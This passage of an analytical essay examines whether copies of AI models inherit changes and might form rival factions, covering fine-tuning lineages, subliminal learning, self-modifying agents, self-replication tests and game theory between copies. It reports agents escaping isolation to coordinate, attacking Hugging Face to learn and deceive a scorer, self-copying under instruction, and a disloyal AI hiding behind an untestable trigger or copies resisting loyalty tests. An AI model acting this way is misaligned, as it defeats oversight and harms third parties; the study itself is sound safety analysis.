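A model with 50 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits. At the rate assumed earlier for unprotected copying, one error per 10⁸ bits, each copy would have about 8,000 wrong bits. But disks and networks correct nearly all errors, and a user can compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one its publisher lists. If the two differ, the user downloads the file again. Later copies therefore inherit the whole model with practically no copy errors.

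Even if a wrong bit got through, it would be unlikely to give a model a new goal. In bfloat16, a common format for weights, flipping the last bit changes a weight by less than 1 per cent, which would make little difference in a model with 50 billion weights. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a typical weight by about 3 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the model's output.

Exact copies can still behave differently, and a bit can flip in the memory of a computer running one of them. Neither changes the stored file, so later copies don't inherit the difference in behavior or the flipped bit.

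### Compressed copies

Developers often compress a model so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Quantisation, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits. Using four bits per weight can shrink a 100-gigabyte file to about 25 gigabytes. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software has to round nearly every weight. This rounding alters far more of the model than copy errors would, but the developer has chosen to accept the loss of precision.

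Copies of the compressed file inherit the rounded weights exactly. Compressing the file again in the same way need not make it worse. For example, rounding 0.237 to the nearest tenth gives 0.2, and rounding it again changes nothing. Kowald's probes, by contrast, lose quality in every generation.

Compressed models are also far less likely to have descendants than fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on new examples (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 18 direct descendants, 13 compressed and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

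### Fine-tuning as descent

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes them, so its effects can build up over generations. Laufer and his co-authors studied this kind of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers measured how closely two models were related by comparing the site's short records of them, not their weights. These records list each model's licence, languages, task and other properties. The researchers counted the terms in each record, counted rarer terms more heavily, and calculated how similar the two sets of counts were. They found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis on the models' documentation and with other measures of similarity.

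Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copy errors would instead make two siblings differ from each other about twice as much as either differed from the parent. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and each of its offspring lists only English, the offspring match each other but not the parent.

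Laufer and colleagues found that several traits moved in a consistent direction:

- Licences differed between parent and child in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases. They tended to move from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" terms, which require derived works to stay open. Some of these changes may have breached the parent's licence.
- Models that supported many languages tended to have descendants that supported fewer, usually including English.
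- Documentation shrank to about half its length, and in about 30 per cent of derived models it contained a phrase showing that software had generated it.
- The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases. It tended to move from basic processing, such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

These traits are labels, and a developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights. Sibling models may also look alike because the same software wrote their documentation. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the models' abilities or goals changed in a consistent direction.

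The study also does not show that selection caused the trends. The researchers measured how offspring differed from their parents, which belongs to the transmission term of Price's equation. They did not measure whether models with permissive licences had more offspring, which would belong to the covariance term, the one that represents selection. They suggest that market pressure explains some of the trends, but market pressure can act without selection if developers all make the same change for the same reason.

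### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer can also train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that it can still pick up traits that the text does not mention. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Cloud's team told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained the student only on these numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats.

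The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appeared for only some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Cloud's team also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

In these experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model, or from models that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. A small enough training step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move such a student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective. The proof doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a noticeable preference for cats.

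*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing when the data is ordinary text. This suggests that fine statistical patterns in the data transmit the trait, rather than the data's meaning.

Researchers disagree about what else the effect requires. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found the effect reliably only with LoRA, but in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) they trace it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity in that direction produced the trait, and removing the direction removed nearly all of the effect.

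*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) challenges both conditions. It reports that traits can pass between models that do not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture, and that LoRA isn't necessary. The experiments used base models, which have not been further trained into chat assistants, so the earlier conditions may still hold in the settings where researchers found them. But developers cannot safely assume that a student model with a different origin will inherit no hidden traits.

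Inheritance through this channel can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. For example, the student of a teacher that prefers emerald might come to prefer a similar colour.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a hidden trait survives repeated transmission. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that mentioned owls, until it named the owl whenever they asked it to choose an animal. They had this teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and used that copy to produce the numbers for the next generation. (They kept the original model in a compressed 4-bit form throughout, so compressed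 models can have descendants if somebody trains them.)

Three such lineages ran for ten generations. The teachers mentioned owls in 100 per cent of answers, the first generation in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The untreated model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. After the first generation, the trait lost an average of about 10 per cent of its remaining strength per generation, and the loss slowed over time. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a low level.

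A simple behavioural test could miss the trait. When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test question. When the researchers added a student's shift to the activity of an untreated model, that model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers at the strongest setting, even without the system prompt. People who select models by their visible behaviour might therefore keep a trait they meant to remove.

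These lineages were not typical. Vo and colleagues made eight teachers in the same way, apart from random choices such as which examples to use. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Two of the three lineages came from teachers that the researchers chose because most of their lists passed. In a fourth lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its output passed the filter and the trait died out.

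### When traits grow stronger

In Vo's experiment the trait faded, but training might also strengthen a trait from one generation to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and hostility to humanity. They trained each generation of models on text from the previous one, without filtering out the trait.

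When every generation started from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. One trait, a mystical and effusive tone, lasted for at least 20 rounds. In tests where the models wrote whole documents, a trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also very sensitive to the amount of data. In one setting, optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to introduce it, but almost disappeared within six rounds when they used 26. When traits grew, the models' writing usually got worse, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

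Traits grew much more reliably when each generation started from the previous one's weights and the researchers used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so each round rewarded the ways the latest model differed from the original. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

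This supports the earlier point that a replicator passes on learned changes if it copies its current state. Starting each generation from a fixed reference copy limits how far a trait can develop, even when the training data comes from altered models.

### Model collapse and random drift

Repeated training on a model's own output can also degrade it more generally. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which successive models lose information about the original data and produce increasingly uniform and meaningless output. Later work showed that collapse depends heavily on what happens to the original data.

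*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that models collapse if each generation's output replaces the previous training data. It also reports that some researchers found no collapse when developers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, or when only a small share of the data came from models. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that adding data this way only delays collapse, and a theoretical result that preventing it requires a substantial share of real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. A lineage that trains only on its predecessor's output is therefore at much greater risk than one that keeps receiving real data, but nobody has established a share of real data that is safe in every case.

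*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats model collapse as a random walk and examines how quickly the training data must grow to prevent it. Suppose each generation estimates an average from 1,000 examples written by its predecessor, and the examples have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate typically differs from the predecessor's average by about 0.03. These errors partly cancel out, so they add up to about 0.3 after 100 generations. If the number of examples instead grew with the square of the generation number, the typical total error would never exceed about 0.04.

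Random drift is the closest these models come to inheriting copy errors. The errors arise because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly, so they would occur even if computers copied every file without a mistake.

### Notes that agents leave

Agents can influence their successors without changing any weights, as in the experiments on inherited goal drift described earlier. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cyber security test in which agents found and followed messages that another agent had left (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*).

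A computer can copy a note exactly, but an agent may shorten or rewrite it before passing it on. If each rewrite has a 2 per cent chance of dropping an instruction, that instruction has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 rewrites. An agent can also add a mistaken conclusion, which its successors may treat as fact. Later agents inherit these changes only if they read the note, so deleting it normally stops the changes from spreading. But if a developer trains a model on the notes, they can influence its weights in ways that remain after the notes are deleted.

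### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers deliberately have AI agents produce altered versions of themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that controls how the model uses its tools. The agent can edit the program but not the model. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses a test instead of a proof.

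Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent analyses records of its own performance on coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

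The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They then gave the best agent from the SWE-bench run different language models without changing its code, to see whether the improvements would still help.

| Tasks | Language model | First agent solved | Best agent solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
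| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 per cent | 33.0 per cent |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 per cent | 30.7 per cent |

The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains are more informative than the scores. The best agents had inherited useful changes, such as more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. The underlying model stayed the same during each run, so all heritable changes were in the program around it.

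When the researchers kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent produced with the archive had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. The archive also preserves good designs while other agents experiment, much as locked copies do in Harris's model.

Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks and the rules for selecting parents, and the agents could not change either. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, this is breeding rather than blind selection. Zhang's team found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that if a test leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeatedly improving an agent on that test could make its faults worse.

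*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by the performance of whole clades, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. This resembles Harris's finding that a program's long-term success depends on its descendants. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so an improvement can pass between lines of descent.

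According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Such a system can change how it produces variants, as an intelligent replicator would. This alone does not let it control the test that determines which variants count as better.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

In all of these cases, people or their software decide which models to copy. To become a replicator, an AI agent would have to obtain its own weights, find computing power, start a copy and keep it running. The copy would then have to do the same. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI introduced in 2025, measures simplified versions of these skills.

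AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may do better.

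An agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of separate tests may replicate successfully far less often, because it has to complete every stage in the same attempt. If there were four stages and it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. An agent that could make five attempts would leave 0.65 working copies on average, so its line would die out. With 20 attempts it would leave 2.6, and the line could grow unless people noticed and shut it down. The number of attempts an agent can make before anyone stops it may therefore matter as much as its skill.

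In 2026, Palisade Research reported that some models had copied themselves to another computer when instructed to. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* notes that the test took place on a controlled network with deliberate weaknesses. An outside security expert doubted that the models would escape notice on a well-monitored network, partly because their files are so large. The test shows that an agent can complete every step of copying itself in favourable conditions, but it does not show that a population of agents could sustain itself in the real world.

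The models in Palisade's test copied both their weights and the software around them. If this copying ever continued over many generations, the weights could stay identical while each agent rewrote its software and notes. Checking the weights alone would then miss the parts most likely to change.

### Where the inherited changes come from

The inherited changes in these studies came from training and design, not from miscopied files. Developers compressed and fine-tuned models, students learned from their teachers' output, and agents rewrote their own programs. This is indirect evidence that copy errors are unimportant, since none of the studies searched the weights for accidental changes. A stronger reason to think so is that computers can check a copied file, and copy it again if needed, with little computation.

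Chance still affects what a model's descendants inherit. Random choices in training determined how much of the output from each teacher model with a preference for owls passed the filter, and finite samples cause the drift that leads to model collapse. A hash cannot detect either effect, because the developer calculates the hash from the finished weights.

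## Whether copies that differ would become rival factions

Training, compression and new software already make the copies of an AI model differ, and an intelligent replicator might vary its copies on purpose. These differences do not make the copies enemies. A mining machine and a telescope builder have no reason to fight if they share the same goal. Even perfect copies may fight over a power supply that can keep only one of them running.

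Whether copies become rivals depends partly on whether their goals refer to whoever has them. Philosophers call such goals agent-relative. "Keep me running" is agent-relative because "me" refers to whichever copy has the goal. "Make as many paperclips as possible" means the same thing to every machine that pursues it, so a paperclip maker loses nothing if a copy makes the paperclips instead. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly agent-relative, so copies of one human brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Error correction would not prevent this, because it would preserve the goal that causes the conflict.

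Copies with different goals can cooperate if they want some of the same outcomes. A paperclip maker and a staple maker both need steel, so both would protect a steelworks from a flood, though they would still have to divide the steel.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose copies on the Moon and copies on Mars dispute one unit of steel. They are equally strong, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the steel, and the winner would take the rest. Each side would therefore get an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units from a war. If neither side cares about the other, both prefer any split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6 units to war.

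Related copies may care about each other's holdings because their goals overlap. Suppose each side values a unit that the other holds at a fraction v of a unit of its own. A split that gives it a share x is then worth

x + v(1 − x)

and war is worth 0.4 + 0.4v. The smallest share that it will accept is

(0.4 − 0.6v) / (1 − v)

If v is one half, a split is worth 0.5 + 0.5x and war is worth 0.6, so each side accepts any share above 0.2. The range of splits that both prefer to war widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. If v is two thirds or more, each side would give up all the steel rather than fight. If the goals are directly opposed (v is −1), the only split both sides would accept is an even one, which is no better than war for either. Omohundro's book lover and a copy that wants to burn books might come close to this.

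Copies with different goals can still have a reason for peace. As long as war is destructive, both sides can gain from a bargain, even if neither cares about the other.

### Why a war could still happen

Wars happen even though some bargain would usually leave both sides better off. One common explanation is that each side has private information. Suppose the Moon copies may have secretly built better weapons, in which case they would win four wars in five, and war would be worth 0.64 units to them instead of 0.4. The Mars copies think there is a 40 per cent chance of this and make a single final offer.

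If the Mars copies offer 0.64, they are sure of peace and keep 0.36. If they offer 0.4, they keep 0.6 as long as the Moon copies don't have better weapons. If the Moon copies do, the offer leads to war, which is worth only 0.16 to the Mars copies. The lower offer is worth 0.424 on average, so the Mars copies make it and accept a 40 per cent chance of war. The Moon copies can't prevent this by announcing that they have better weapons, because they would have reason to say so even if they didn't.

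Shared values can remove this danger. If v is one half, the safe offer falls to 0.44. Making that offer is worth 0.78 to the Mars copies, counting the value they place on the Moon's share. A low offer of 0.2 is worth only 0.73 on average, so they make the safe offer and keep the peace.

The other explanation is that nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose the two sides are equally strong today, but the Moon copies are growing faster and will eventually have a 90% chance of winning a war. The Moon copies promise to keep an even split, but once they are stronger, they can demand all but 0.08 units, since that is all the Mars copies could then expect from fighting. If most of the steel's value lies in the future, the Mars copies do better to attack now, while they can still expect 0.4 units from fighting.

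Here a v of one half is not enough to prevent war. The Moon copies would still prefer to take everything. That outcome would be worth 0.5 to the Mars copies, while an immediate war would be worth 0.6. The Mars copies would let the Moon copies take everything only if v were at least two thirds. Moderately similar goals can therefore prevent a war over hidden weapons without preventing one over broken promises.

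### Superorganisms

Copies would have less to fight about if they cared more about a common aim than about themselves. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition could produce superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A whole brain emulation is software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work.

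An emulation willing to be deleted would be very productive, because its owner could save it at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. If emulations were so plentiful that wages barely covered the cost of running them, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism drive out emulations that refused deletion.

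The group's members would also stay alike. It could test copies of one saved mind thoroughly, and each copy could agree to be deleted before its experiences changed its values.

Shulman gives several reasons why an emulation might agree. It might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening, or value a cause more than its own survival, as some soldiers do. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them care about each other. If emulation A creates B and C and cares equally about both, it will be better satisfied when they care equally about one another.

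There is little evidence for this willingness. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the question was about a person's successor, not other copies living at the same time.

Unity within a group can make war between groups more likely. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Individuals who value their own lives would see this as a disaster. A superorganism might regard the losses as no worse than everyday deletions, since it could replace them with new copies. In the steel example, if each side lost only 5 per cent of what it valued in a war, the range of acceptable splits would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.475–0.525.

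Shulman also suggests how two superorganisms could enforce promises to each other. Each would contribute copies to joint teams that would inspect both territories for treaty breaches, and every team member could raise the alarm independently. So that they could not pass on military secrets, the teams would run inside a program that both sides could examine, send only short public messages, and regularly return to a saved state. Many superorganisms might eventually merge their enforcement into a single world authority. Shulman thinks they would try to do this before they spread into space, partly to avoid the race between colonisers that Hanson described.

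### Whether advanced AIs would be alike

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AIs to be alike even without superorganisms. He thinks that training will be so expensive that most systems will be copies or variants of a few models, and that rival developers will use similar methods. One supporter of this argument compared AIs to military aircraft. Nearly all fighters were cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second, whichever country built them. A group that needed several specialised AIs would probably need the same kinds as its rivals, so whole groups might resemble each other too.

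The comparison also shows that similar designs don't guarantee cooperation, since those aircraft were built to shoot each other down. Two AIs with the same design could likewise serve opposing armies.

Similar training might still produce similar goals. One participant in the discussion expected that AIs whose training went wrong would end up with random goals, which they would be unlikely to share. Hubinger disagreed because he expects faulty training to favour simpler substitutes for the intended goal, so different training runs would tend to go wrong in the same way. But AIs that went wrong in the same way could still have conflicting interests. If every AI learned to maximise the money in its own account, they would all have the same agent-relative goal and would compete for the same money.

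### Copies that can predict each other

Similarity could help copies cooperate in another way. Suppose a surprise attack on a peaceful side wins 0.9 units and leaves the victim with nothing. If both sides stay peaceful, each has 0.5, and if both attack, each ends up with 0.4. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.5 if the other is peaceful, and 0.4 instead of nothing if the other attacks. If both sides follow this reasoning, both attack, and each gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would have had in peace.

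Two exact copies with the same information will make the same decision. A copy that takes this into account has only two possible results to compare, 0.5 if both keep the peace and 0.4 if both attack, so it keeps the peace. Some participants in online discussions of self-replicating AI expect copies around different stars to cooperate this way without needing war, even after some mutations.

Mutations weaken the argument because the copies may no longer decide alike. If they make the same choice with probability r, a copy that treats its own decision as evidence of the other's expects 0.5r from peace and 0.4r + 0.9(1 − r) from attack. Peace is better only if r is above 0.9. Copies with identical code may also decide differently if their circumstances differ, for example if one has more weapons.

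There is also the objection in principle that one copy's decision does not cause the other's, so a copy that considers only the effects of its own actions will still attack. Copies that reason cooperatively do better against each other, but a changed copy could exploit them if they mistook it for an unchanged one.

### Agents that found each other

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how similar AIs coordinate. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks in a cyber security test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging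 Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model. Agents with the same task formed teams with their "exact duplicates". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the collective. Another agent removed a script that could have helped the others, because the script might have spoiled that agent's own result. The agents set rules for pausing and vetoing work on shared tools, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

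The agents formed a large coalition without copy errors or inherited differences. They had different tasks but a common interest in deceiving the scorer, which fits the view that a shared outcome matters more than being identical. Training may also explain part of the coalition's behaviour, since a researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. METR used other AI agents to analyse most of the material and warned that these agents might have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

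The incident is weaker evidence about factions. The agents attacked another organisation's computers, not a rival group of copies, and OpenAI had started every agent, so nobody could observe whether their descendants would inherit an allegiance. The incident does show that checking copies for accidental changes would not stop them from forming a group their owner doesn't want.

### Distance, inequality and experience

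Copies around different stars would find it harder to stay united. In one online discussion, a participant argued that each star would in effect be sovereign. An attacking ship would use nearly all its fuel to slow down, and might arrive as a factory no bigger than a couple of vending machines. The defenders would see its engine from far away and have time to build many more weapons than it could carry. A central authority might therefore be unable to retake a star that rebelled, unless it had much better technology or a secret way to disable the defenders.

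The same difficulty makes war less attractive. Suppose an expedition uses a tenth of a star's resources and has a 5 per cent chance of capturing another star, which would keep 80 per cent of its original value. On average, the attacker would gain 4 per cent of a star's value and use up 10 per cent. Distance can therefore divide copies into separate powers without leading them to fight.

Unequal resources don't rule out a bargain either. If the Moon copies have a three in four chance of winning a war, and war is worth 0.6 to them and 0.2 to the Mars copies, both sides prefer a split that gives the Moon copies between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. But an existing even split would be unstable, because the Moon copies would expect more from war than the 0.5 they have. If one side also grows faster than the other, the problem of unenforceable promises returns.

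Separate experience can make copies misjudge each other. Suppose each side believes it would win a war 70 per cent of the time. Each then expects 0.56 units from fighting, and no split of one unit can give both that much. Identical minds with identical evidence would not disagree like this, but copies could after centuries in different places.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that colonies could agree, before separating, on a rule for settling any differences when they met again. Error correction would preserve the text of the rule but wouldn't make a stronger colony obey it, so the colonies would also need to preserve the wish to follow it or a way to punish those that didn't.

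### Probes that prey on other probes

Some writers have suggested that mutant probes would eat the others, and that this explains why we see none. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the equations that biologists use for predators and prey. He simulated 500 stars joined in a network along which probes could travel. In his basic example, if R is the number of ordinary probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands, the changes per million years, apart from travel, are

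change in R = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

change in P = PR − P

Without predators, each star would support 20,000 ordinary probes. With them, the two populations rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years before settling at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators per star. That is 95 per cent fewer ordinary probes than without predators, but still about half a million across the network. When very few probes travel between stars, the network takes up to 400 million years to settle, at similar totals. When the ordinary probes' growth rate varies from star to star, the cycles continue.

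Forgan concluded that predators would not keep us from detecting the probes. He kept the stars in fixed positions and assumed that their raw materials never ran out. He also left out the possibility that predators eat each other, which might let more of the ordinary probes survive.

The predators in his model starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely, because a mutation that made a probe eat its relatives would probably leave it able to use asteroids as well. When they added this ability, the predators no longer declined as prey became scarce. The predators drove the original probes to extinction and spread in their place, even if the mutation happened only once.

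An earlier paper, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), argues that predators could never catch all the ordinary probes. If the first predator appears 400 light years from the home world when the ordinary probes have spread 1,000 light years in every direction, the frontier is 600 light years away on one side and 1,400 on the other. Predators also have to stop and reproduce, so they advance no faster than their prey. If they reproduced less often, they might overtake some of the prey, but only in one direction. The argument holds for a mutation behind the frontier, but a predator that arose at the frontier would have no gap to close there.

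According to Chen and colleagues, predation begins when a mutation stops a probe from recognising its relatives as its own kind. They advise against adding a code that shuts down any probe whose recognition fails, because if feeding depended on recognition, one mutation would be more likely to affect both and might produce predators that ate only the original probes. The total population would then go through cycles or level off instead of growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues would see that as a failure because they want the probes to spread, but a designer who feared runaway mutants might prefer it.

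These models assume the conflict they describe. In them, predators attack every ordinary probe they meet, leave each other alone, and never negotiate. That may be right for simple machines, which cannot bargain. Intelligent probes could weigh the risks of fighting and might find mining an asteroid safer than attacking an armed relative.

### Splintering or drifting together

Finnveden warned that random errors might leave a civilisation divided, and thought this more likely than a slow change in the whole civilisation's values. If he is right, even a civilisation that didn't mind value drift would want to prevent such errors.

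Independent errors tend to make copies differ from one another. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of a random change in its goals, about ten will change, probably each in a different way. The other 990 or so keep the original goals, so the group's values overall hardly change. A shared experience or a shared flaw in how the copies learn is more likely to change them all in the same direction.

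But ten copies with ten different goals would not be a faction unless they found a common interest or one of them had descendants that shared its goals. The earlier an error occurs, the larger the share of the population that can inherit it. In Ellery's expansion, where the population triples each generation, there are 27 probes after three generations. If one of them acquires a new goal and passes it on faithfully, its line will make up 3.7 per cent of the population from then on, or about 10 billion probes by the 24th generation. An error in the 24th generation affects one probe among 282 billion. The early copies therefore need the most careful checks.

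### Checking loyalty

A checksum can show that a copy's code has changed, but a copy that learns is supposed to change. *AGI and Lock-in* considers how AIs could instead check whether another AI still has the goals it should. The simplest way is to simulate important situations, such as a crisis or a chance to report a traitor, and see what the AI does. Testers at least as capable as the AI could anticipate how it might recognise a test, and remove the clues. To test a more capable AI, many slightly weaker testers could work together to examine each decision.

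Testers cannot simulate every situation an AI might meet. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can be impractical even for a powerful computer. A disloyal AI could behave well until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who did not know them could not create this situation. The suggested remedy is to supervise an AI closely whenever it meets such an unprecedented input.

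Testers might also examine the AI's internal computations. If they understood these well enough, they could look for disloyal goals directly, or make the AI believe that no test was taking place. They could also monitor for a change in its goals without reading the argument that caused it, since that argument might change the testers too. The three authors think it more likely than not that an institution could achieve a high degree of transparency if it chose its AIs for this purpose and made the large sacrifices required, though they are significantly uncertain.

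In a large population, even a good test for disloyalty can accuse many loyal copies. Suppose that one copy in a million is disloyal, and that a test catches 99 per cent of disloyal copies but also accuses one loyal copy in 1,000. Among a billion copies, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 disloyal ones and accuse about a million loyal ones. Members of a superorganism might accept deletion on such evidence, but copies that valued their own survival would have a reason to resist the tests together, even if none of their goals had changed. Giving the accused copies a second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the number of loyal copies condemned to about 1,000.
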